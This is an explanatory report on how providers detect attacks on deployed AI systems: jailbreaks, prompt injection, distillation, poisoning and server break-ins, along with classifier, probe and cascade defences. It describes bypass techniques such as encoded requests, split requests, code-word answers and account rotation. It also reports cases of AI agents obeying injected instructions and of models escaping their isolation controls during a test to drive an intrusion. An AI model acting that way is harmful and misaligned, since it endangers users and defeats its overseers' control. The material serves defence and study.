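# Detecting attacks on deployed AI systems: how it works, what it costs, how long it takes and who is behind them

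## What counts as an attack on a deployed AI system, and what does it mean to detect one?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large language models, which produce text or code in response to written requests, and let other people use them. A deployed system is a model in use outside the team that built it. Most of its users are honest, but some want to get help with a crime, copy the model or rob other users. Attack detection means noticing such activity among a great deal of ordinary use. It builds on older computer security, where firms watch their networks for intruders and their email for malicious files. Language models add a difficulty because they take instructions in everyday language, so a harmful request can look much like a harmless one.

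### The parts of a deployed system

The model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer fixes during training. A lot of ordinary software surrounds it. Users reach the model through an interface, such as a chat application or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' programs send requests and receive answers. The provider uses accounts and API keys to identify who is making a request and whom to bill. A key is a secret string of characters that works for anyone who has it. Many systems also connect the model to tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a code repository. A model that uses such tools to carry out a task in several steps is called an agent. Data pipelines bring in documents and training examples, and all of this runs on servers.

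*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attackers by what they control. Anyone with an account can send the model hostile requests. Someone who can edit a web page or document that the model will later read can attack it without an account. Someone who can slip examples into the training data can shape the model before its release. Someone who can change the model's parameters, through a service for further training or because the developer has published them, can make it stop refusing dangerous requests.

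The servers and keys behind an AI system attract the same thieves as those of any other online business. Criminals constantly search public code, mobile apps and websites for API keys that customers have left exposed, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of abuse of the company's Claude models.

The parts of a deployed AI system often belong to different organisations. One company may train the model, another may build an application on it, and a third may own the servers, so often no single defender sees everything an attacker does.

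### Five kinds of attack

Catalogues of attacks on AI are long. The US non-profit MITRE maintains a public one, *ATLAS* (2026), and has reported adding more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and moving to monthly updates (MITRE, 2026). Five broad kinds are enough to start with for someone trying to notice attacks.

**Misuse through jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. One method is to write the request in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the model can still decode the request but may not refuse it, because the encoded text may look unlike anything in its safety training.

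In a **prompt injection** attack, the attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system serves the attacker instead of its user. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison) describes a case in which a user asked the Superhuman email assistant to summarise recent mail. One of the emails contained hidden instructions, and the assistant sent the contents of dozens of other messages, some financial, legal or medical, to a form that the attacker controlled. This kind of attack is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) adds that the attack may work even without any direct input from the user.

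**Distillation attacks.** Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but it becomes an attack when someone collects the answers at scale and without permission. The largest case Anthropic has measured involved operators whom it links to the Chinese company Alibaba. Each of their requests included a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning, and they saved the results as training material. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Distillation copies what a model can do without recovering its parameters, and that may be enough for a competitor.

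**Poisoned or specially altered inputs.** A small change to an image can make a vision system misread it. The best-known example is a stop sign that a car's software mistakes for a speed limit sign. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, perhaps by buying web domains that supply pages to a public dataset. This can create a backdoor, a word or phrase that makes the trained model misbehave whenever it appears. The harm may come years after the tampering, so a defender could detect the attack either when the data is changed or when the model misbehaves.

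**Break-ins to servers or accounts.** In July 2026 an intruder got into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the entry to a malicious dataset. When the company's software processed it, the dataset exploited two flaws and ran its own code on a Hugging Face machine. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. This was a break-in rather than poisoning because the aim was to run code, not to corrupt a model.

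Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous AI agent system, not a person, drove the intrusion, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then revealed its own models' involvement. OpenAI later explained in a technical report that the models had got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during an internal test of their hacking abilities. Detection therefore has to start from what an intruder does, because there may be no criminal or motive to look for.

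Real incidents often combine several kinds of attack. In early 2026, an attacker put instructions in the title of an issue (a public problem report) on the code-hosting site GitHub. An AI bot that sorted these reports for Cline, a coding tool, followed the instructions. This gave the attacker a credential for publishing Cline's software, and developers downloaded a tampered version about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The incident began as a prompt injection and ended as an account break-in, and each stage left different traces.

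### Attacks on the system and attacks carried out with it

In all of these cases, someone subverts the AI system itself or gets past its restrictions. In much of what providers report, the attacker instead uses the model as a tool against somebody else. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile treats securing AI systems and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate areas of work.

Anthropic describes an espionage operation that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, many of them government bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The company considers the operation consistent with Russian state activity. The operation's AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. The victims could look for this attack in their own networks, but Anthropic could look for it only in the requests that reached Claude.

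People can use a model against others without jailbreaking it. Anthropic also found a network of fake dating apps in which Claude played the invented partners, sending roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operator's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play service and no single exchange revealed the fraud, so a detector that looked only for jailbreaks would have missed nearly all of it.

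Sometimes one attacker does both. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing environment, causing it to expose the vendor's API keys. The attacker used those keys to continue attacking the vendor and to attack unrelated targets. Requests made with a stolen key look to the model's provider as if they come from the customer who owns it.

### Prevention, detection and response

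NIST (2024) gives the standard vocabulary in its Cybersecurity Framework, a guide for organisations of any size. "Protect" covers safeguards that make an attack less likely or less damaging. "Detect" means finding and analysing possible attacks and compromises. "Respond" covers action on a detected incident. NIST advises organisations to work on all three at the same time, protecting and detecting continuously and always being ready to respond.

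Prevention works whether or not anyone notices the attack. For instance, Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, which makes harvested answers less useful for training another model. At Hugging Face, detection was the alert that flagged the intrusion. The response was to close the flaws, revoke credentials, rebuild machines and inform the police.

Some measures both detect attacks and prevent them from succeeding. For example, a classifier is a model that scores text or activity for signs of attack. If it scores a request as dangerous and the system withholds the answer, the classifier has both detected the attack and prevented it from succeeding. If the system only logs the result, the classifier has only detected the attack. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the network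 company Cisco, uses "guardrails" for a layer that both detects and blocks. This overlap makes it hard to say how much a company spends on detection and how much on prevention.

The Cisco researchers also explain that prevention alone is not enough, because no known approach stops every new attack on a language model. They compare this with antivirus software, which has never guaranteed immunity and relies on close observation and fast updates. Their system turns reports of new attacks into simple text-matching rules that they can release without waiting to retrain a model, so detecting an attack in one place can help prevent it elsewhere. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a similar process. Investigators study the activity they find, identify the actor when the evidence allows, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the classifiers.

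### What a defender can observe

The most direct evidence of an attack is the text of the user's prompts, the model's answers, and any documents or web pages the model reads. This text is also easy to misjudge. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any business might send this prompt, but it becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

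The model's internal values are a less obvious source. These are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text, and they can carry information about that text. An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads them. Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, which excludes companies that rent access through an API. Vassilev and colleagues list searching for backdoors inside models among the proposed defences against tampering.

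Account and payment records show who signed up, where they signed up from, which card they used and when they sent requests. For example, shared payment methods and synchronised timing helped Anthropic connect accounts that it traced to the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

Finally there is telemetry, the records of what networks, servers and connected tools did. Hugging Face found its intruder this way. An AI system sorted the company's security signals, and several of them together pointed to a compromise.

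| Kind of attack | Where it tends to show | Where it tends to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse through jailbreaks | Prompts and answers; internal values | Server telemetry, since requests use the normal interface |
| Prompt injection | Text the system reads; records of what its tools then do | Account records, since the user is genuine |
| Distillation attack | Account, payment and timing records across many accounts | Any single prompt |
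| Poisoned or altered inputs | Training files; the input itself; possibly internal values | Account and payment records |
| Break-in to servers or accounts | Network and server telemetry; unusual use of a key | Prompts, unless the intruder also uses the model |

The table gives tendencies only. A stolen key, for instance, puts an innocent customer's name on the account record.

### How to measure a detector

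Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 requests, of which 50 are attacks, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless requests | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are attacks, here 40 of 59, or about 68%. The last two are easy to confuse. In this example, nearly a third of the flagged requests are harmless even though the false-positive rate is only 2%, and precision falls further when attacks are rarer than one in twenty.

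Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a lower threshold, the same detector might catch 47 of the 50 attacks but also flag 95 harmless requests. Its true-positive rate would rise to 94% and its false-positive rate to 10%, while its precision would drop to about 33%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed attack does and what happens to the people who sent the 95 harmless requests.

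False alarms can hurt defenders too. When Hugging Face tried to analyse an intrusion into its systems with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. When Google staff searched an archive of public web pages for planted instructions, most simple matches came from harmless material such as research papers and articles about prompt injection. The staff therefore searched for common phrases first, had the company's Gemini model judge the matches, and checked the results by hand. This limited the pages that Gemini and the staff had to examine, but it missed injections with unusual wording.

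In practice, the number of unflagged attacks, 10 in the table, is much harder to obtain than the other numbers. A provider can review its alarms to estimate precision, but it has no list of the attacks it missed. Published true-positive rates therefore usually come from tests with prepared attacks, and they are reliable only to the extent that those attacks resemble real ones.

### Checks during the answer and reviews afterwards

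A provider can run a detector while the model is answering or review the records later. A check during the answer can prevent harm, but it has to be fast and use little enough compute to run on ordinary traffic, and it often has little more than the current conversation to work from. Such a check suits jailbreaks and many prompt injections, where the key evidence may be in a single text.

Reviewing activity later leaves time to compare thousands of requests, accounts or server events. This is the better way to find a distillation campaign or a fraud like the dating apps, where each exchange looks innocent. After its break-in, Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. The intruder already had the credentials by then, so the review could only limit the damage and help to recognise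 the same attacker again. A later review also needs records, which a provider may not have if it has agreed not to keep a customer's prompts and answers.

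## How is a malicious request recognised while the model is answering?

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most chat services show the text as it is generated, so a check that waited for the whole answer would either come too late or keep every user waiting. Providers therefore score the request and the partial answer while the model is still running, and stop the answer if the score passes a threshold.

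Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published detailed accounts of checks that run while the model is answering. Anthropic's research deals mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's with hacking. In these fields a few detailed answers could do serious harm, so finding them a week later would be too late.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system with two classifiers that Anthropic had developed by January 2025. The input classifier scored the user's prompt and could block it before the model answered. The output classifier, which did not see the prompt, estimated at every token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. The system cut the answer off if this estimate rose too high.

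Suppose someone asks how to purify a restricted chemical. If the request is in plain words, the input classifier should block it. If the user presents it as part of a story and the input classifier misses it, the output classifier can still stop the answer when the purification steps begin to appear.

Both classifiers were language models that Anthropic had trained further for this job. The name comes from their "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed. For example, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but not scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote sample requests and answers, some allowed and some forbidden. The researchers then made more samples by translating these, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new samples,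 without waiting for real attacks.

Anthropic paid people to attack a prototype and report what worked, a practice called red-teaming. The aim was to find universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on nearly every question in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their reports answered all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype was useless as a product because it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

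An improved version used smaller classifiers and many more harmless examples. In automated tests on chemical weapons, fewer than 5% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it refused about 19 more than the model alone, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It needed an estimated 23.7% more compute on typical traffic. People had not attacked this version directly, so the system with the best evidence of robustness was not the one with an acceptable refusal rate and compute use.

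### Why judging prompt and answer apart left gaps

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around the paired classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker breaks a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and scatters them through a longer text, such as a computer program, so that the input classifier receives only the pieces. The attacker then asks the model to put them together.

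The other method disguises the answer. An attacker might ask the model to use innocent code words, and in one case the model referred to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". Someone who reads both the prompt and the answer can work out what the words stand for, but the output classifier received only the answer.

Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Under two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

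### Scoring the answer together with its prompt

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores each part of the answer with the whole conversation in view. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model produces them, reusing its earlier work on the prompt. A sentence about food flavourings looks more suspicious when the prompt has defined them as reagents. The fragments of a split request also become easier to recognise once the model starts to reassemble them.

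The researchers did not need a special training method, because their existing input classifier already worked well in this role. However, the safeguard used about 50% more compute in total, because a larger model now scored the answers instead of the small one in the paired system.

To compare the systems, Anthropic again paid people to attack them, this time with eight target questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the paired classifiers (0.0187 per thousand) and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (0.0089 per thousand).

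### Passing only doubtful cases to the expensive classifier

Most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of it wastes compute. A cascade is a series of detectors in which one that uses little compute screens everything and passes doubtful cases to one that uses more. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade from two exchange classifiers, the first of which uses about a third as much compute as the second.

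When the first classifier flags an exchange, the system sends it to a better classifier instead of refusing the request. A false alarm at this stage uses some extra compute but doesn't annoy a customer, so the researchers could set a low threshold. At that threshold, the first classifier flagged the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data. It needs to be this sensitive because an attack it misses never reaches the better classifier.

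The saving is easy to work out. Let the cost of running the expensive classifier on one exchange be 1:

- The cheap classifier runs on everything, at a cost of about 0.33 per exchange.
- The expensive one runs on about 10% of exchanges, which adds 0.10 on average.
- The total is 0.43, so the cascade costs less than half as much as running the expensive classifier on everything.

The lightweight first-stage classifier, which runs on every exchange, accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or about 77%. Halving its share would save almost 0.17, whereas passing on half as many exchanges would save only 0.05. The first stage is therefore the better place to start when making such a cascade more efficient.

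The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Only part of this saving came from the cascade, because the new version of the more compute-intensive classifier already used a third as much compute as the old one. Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, or 0.0088 per thousand, about the same rate as before. No participant found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme did, although Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

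### Reading the model's own activations

The internal values that an activation probe reads are called activations. Each layer of the model produces a list of them for every token, and the system normally discards them after use. For token *t*, the simplest probe estimates the probability of harm as:

pₜ = σ(w · xₜ + b)

Here xₜ is the list of activations at that token, w is an equally long list of weights, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. This gives a raw score, zₜ, which can be any number. The sigmoid function, σ, converts this score into a probability between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 50%, 3 becomes about 95%, and −3 becomes about 5%. Training finds values of w and b that separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer of the model because using fewer layers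 gave worse results.

A single odd word can produce a high score in a harmless conversation. The researchers therefore trained the probe on the average raw score of the latest 16 tokens:

sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens have a raw score of −2 and one stray token scores 10. The stray token alone would look almost certainly harmful, but the average is (10 − 30) / 16 = −1.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 22%. A harmful passage should keep scores high for many tokens in a row, so it still raises the average. Windows much longer or shorter than 16 tokens worked less well. In live use, the system blends each new score into a running average, so it stores one number instead of the last 16.

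The training labels caused another difficulty because each one applies to a whole exchange. Two conversations might open with the same harmless chemistry lesson before one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% during the lesson, since the same words appear once under each label. The researchers therefore weighted each position in proportion to e^(sₜ/τ), where τ is a constant set to 1. Positions with high scores then dominate the training, and those with clearly negative scores hardly count. The probe incurs almost no penalty for scoring the lesson as harmless, even in the conversation that turns to weapons, but a heavy one for a confident alarm in a harmless conversation. This suits live use, where one alarm is enough to end an answer.

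Probes take very little compute. In the researchers' example, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

The researchers then tested a probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They set every detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The probe stopped more attacks than the cascade's low-compute classifier and almost as many as its high-compute one. It missed about 1.4% of the attacks but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

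Averaging the scores of the probe and the expensive classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two classifiers. The two classifiers ranked the attacks more similarly than the probe and the expensive classifier did, which suggests that the probe and the expensive classifier make different mistakes. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final text. That claim cannot be tested on the recorded attacks, because none were designed to fool a probe.

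### One request through the combined system

The final system puts the probe first and guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose that the user from the earlier example now hides the question about a restricted chemical in a riddle. As the model works through the conversation, the probe updates its score token by token. For about 94.5% of traffic the score stays below the threshold and the system does nothing more. If the riddle pushes it over, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small Claude Haiku 4.5 model. The system then combines the two raw scores:

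final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2. The system refuses if this is above the final threshold. A high probe score can outweigh a slightly negative classifier score, or vice versa.

In the new cascade, the first stage uses almost no compute and about 5.5% of traffic reaches the second. The total compute is therefore roughly 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade, which is the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Their headline 40-fold saving compares the final system with the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four designs. Compared with the original pair of classifiers, the saving is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that running the system on Claude Opus 4 traffic would add roughly 1% to compute.

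| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per thousand queries | Compute (first system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
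| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

The saving in compute is much better established than the gain in robustness, however. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is weak evidence of a lower rate. At the first system's rate, that many queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and if each find is independent, one or none would still turn up by chance about 12% of the time. The tests also differed, because between the second and third systems Anthropic replaced half of the target questions and changed the rewards, and the model behind the classifiers changed too.

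The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. The final system's refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without affecting users. That figure includes any real attacks. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. Against that version, the drop is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it.

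### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Google DeepMind used a similar design when it trained probes to recognise requests for help with hacking in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). These requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones, since a security engineer and an attacker may ask about the same flaw. The probes score only the prompt, including earlier turns of the conversation, and use the activations of one layer in the middle of the model.

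The main difficulty was long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so a programmer can paste in several code repositories, and an attacker can hide a harmful request among them. The activations from such prompts do not fit in the training hardware's memory, and the workarounds made training probes on them 22 times as expensive. The researchers therefore wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

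A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores over the whole prompt. This works for a paragraph, but a few dozen suspicious tokens among 900,000 harmless ones barely change the average. The averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but among 900,000 harmless tokens a few are likely to score high by chance. One probe of this type caught every attack in the long prompts tested but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

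The researchers chose a design that combines the two ideas by taking a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and then using the highest of these averages. A short harmful passage can still stand out, but one stray token has less influence, much as in Anthropic's smoothing. This probe missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts.

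A false alarm on one long prompt in 80 is still a lot for a service with many users. The researchers therefore added a language model for the uncertain cases and gave the probe two thresholds:

- If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system treats it as an attack.
- If the score falls between them, a language model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompt and decides.

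Anthropic's system runs a second check on everything its probe flags. Google DeepMind's rule skips that check when the probe is very confident, which saves computation but leaves the probe's most confident mistakes uncorrected.

The combination sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a combination can outperform Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. These two figures probably describe different threshold settings, because sending 8% of average prompts to Flash would cost about one twelfth as much as sending all of them. At most settings the error ranges overlap, so the methods could rank differently in another test.

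When measuring error, the researchers gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, because real attacks are rare and they wanted to block almost no ordinary users. A detector can therefore have a low overall error and still miss many attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote hacking requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

Google has used the findings to put probes into its public Gemini services. A cheaper detector lets a provider check all of its traffic, but Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to the defence. They add that preventing such attacks may be extremely hard or impossible.

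### Weaker answers in place of refusals

Anthropic's later models use the same basic design. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes their safeguards against hacking. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a trained language model. That model's output and the probe's score together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic weighted the training examples towards long tasks carried out by agents, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

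The response to an alarm has changed more than the detector has. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries on some topics, which the company calls a fallback. The user still gets an answer, but without the stronger model's abilities in the dangerous field. Because a false alarm does less damage this way, the company can use a more sensitive detector.

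Anthropic used this freedom most in biology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including many that were very likely harmless. This let it release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had perfected the classifier first. In August it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results or symptoms now usually reach the stronger model, but virology and toxicology research questions still do not.

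Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. Fewer than one session in 20 therefore had one, compared with one query in 2,000 for the system on Sonnet 4.5. These rates are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and Fable's classifiers cover more topics. Still, a difference this large suggests that the flag rate depends heavily on what a company chooses to flag, as well as on how well its classifier works.

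### How long the user waits

Monitoring an answer can add both computation and delay. A probe adds little of either, because it uses numbers the model has already produced. A separate classifier has to process the text itself, and the user waits if the service holds text back until the classifier has scored it. Otherwise, the user may see part of a harmful answer before it has been scored. This happened by accident in Anthropic's first red-teaming programme, when a programming error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One participant's report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to this error.

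A cascade delays some requests more than others. Most pass only the quick first check, but a doubtful one has to go through both, so its user may wait longer even though the checks add little compute on average. The published measurements give little information about this delay. Sharma and colleagues report their main overheads as compute, as do Cunningham and colleagues, and a compute overhead of 1% does not mean that answers take 1% longer. The cybersecurity section of the system card for Fable 5.1 gives no delay in milliseconds.

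### Harmful tasks made of harmless requests

Outside testers attacked Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards before its release. The security company 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker from another company, Gray Swan, tried to get answers to 200 harmful or borderline questions and obtained useful information on two.

A third company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the real aim. But in ten sessions, its testers split the task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as fixing a flaw, testing the fix or explaining how a type of flaw works. They never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal. Four of these sessions produced a working attack, each time after a weaker model had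 supplied the critical steps. Anthropic notes that the method took a lot of manual work and that each success was specific to its task. A more sensitive threshold would not have solved the problem, because each request looked like ordinary defensive or educational work.

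## How is an attack spread over many requests or accounts recognised?

Any check that judges one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many requests. The testers who divided a hacking task into permitted requests exploited this limit. Such a check also gives Anthropic's data-analyst prompt the same score whether it arrives once or fifty thousand times, so no threshold can distinguish a business using it honestly from a competitor collecting training data.

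The provider therefore has to keep a history of requests and look for patterns in it. Researchers developed the basic methods on image classifiers some years before anyone copied language models on a large scale.

### Early detectors for image classifiers

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign". To copy one through its interface, an attacker sends it many pictures, records the labels and trains another classifier on the labelled pictures. Early attackers had few real pictures, so they made more by altering those in fixed-size steps.

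Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, used this habit to detect the copying. Their system follows each client separately:

- It compares each new picture with the client's earlier pictures that received the same label, and records the distance to the nearest one.
- Once it has more than 100 distances, it tests how closely they fit a bell curve. The test gives a number between 0 and 1, and a low number means a poor fit.
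- If the number falls below a set value, it raises an alarm.

The pictures an honest client sends vary naturally, so the distances between them roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker who sends artificial pictures chooses the distances between them, so the same few values keep recurring.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, the system caught two kinds of attack within 130 queries, soon after the attacker had switched from real pictures to artificial ones. It raised no false alarms on simulated honest clients. On a classifier of traffic signs, however, the setting that avoided all false alarms missed one attack, which used such large steps that the distances between its queries resembled those between real pictures. A more sensitive setting caught this attack after 440 queries, but it also raised many false alarms when an honest client sent a series of photographs of one sign taken from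 an approaching car.

An attacker who knows the method can add dummy queries that restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least three to ten dummy queries for each useful one. *D-ADD* (2025) reports a more basic weakness, which is that some later attacks query the classifier with real pictures from unrelated collections, and the distances between these pictures look ordinary.

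*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) uses query history to detect a different attack, in which someone alters a picture slightly until the classifier mislabels it. An attacker who receives only labels needs thousands of nearly identical queries to find the right alteration. The detector uses a small network trained to give similar short codes to pictures that look alike. It measures the average distance from each new code to the 50 nearest codes from the same account, and raises an alarm if that distance is below a threshold. The threshold was set so that only 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger the alarm.

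The provider closes an account after each alarm, so Chen and colleagues measured an attack by the number of accounts it would use up. One attack needed about 14,700 queries on average and triggered 288 alarms, while another needed about 325,000 and triggered 6,377. Both triggered about one alarm per 51 queries, which is almost as early as possible because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison. They also tried to disguise one of the attacks by rotating each picture or changing its brightness before sending it, but every version that worked still triggered over a hundred alarms on average.

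The original attacks still succeeded every time if the attacker had enough accounts. An attacker who switched accounts after every 50 queries would never trigger an alarm, and would need about 295 accounts for the smaller attack, only slightly more than the 288 that the detector would otherwise have closed. The defence works by making attacks use up accounts, so its strength depends on how expensive accounts are.

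Its designers also have to decide how similar two queries must be to count as suspicious, which involves a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Designers had tuned such systems largely by trial and error before Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on their detection rates in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

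### Adding up evidence over a conversation

With a language model, the shortest useful history is a single conversation. A monitor can score each turn for signs of harm, but if it waits for one high score it will miss an attacker who never sends an openly harmful message. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up weaker signs:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ), with G₀ = 0

Here Gᵢ is the running total after turn *i*, and ℓᵢ is the evidence from that turn. The monitor calculates ℓᵢ as the natural logarithm of how many times as likely the turn's score is in an attack as in an honest conversation. A score three times as likely in an attack adds about 1.10, and a score half as likely subtracts about 0.69. The monitor stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold, which the provider sets according to how many false alarms it can accept.

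The following invented example uses a threshold of 3:

| Turn | Openly escalating attack: ratio | ℓ | Total | Carefully split attack: ratio | ℓ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.10 | 1.79 | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.39 | 3.18 (alarm) | 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Each turn of the escalating attack scores well below the threshold, but their total crosses it. The total can't fall below zero, which stops an attacker from using small talk to offset later suspicious turns. Without this rule, ten harmless turns at −0.69 would bring the total to −6.9, and the three suspicious turns that follow would go unnoticed.

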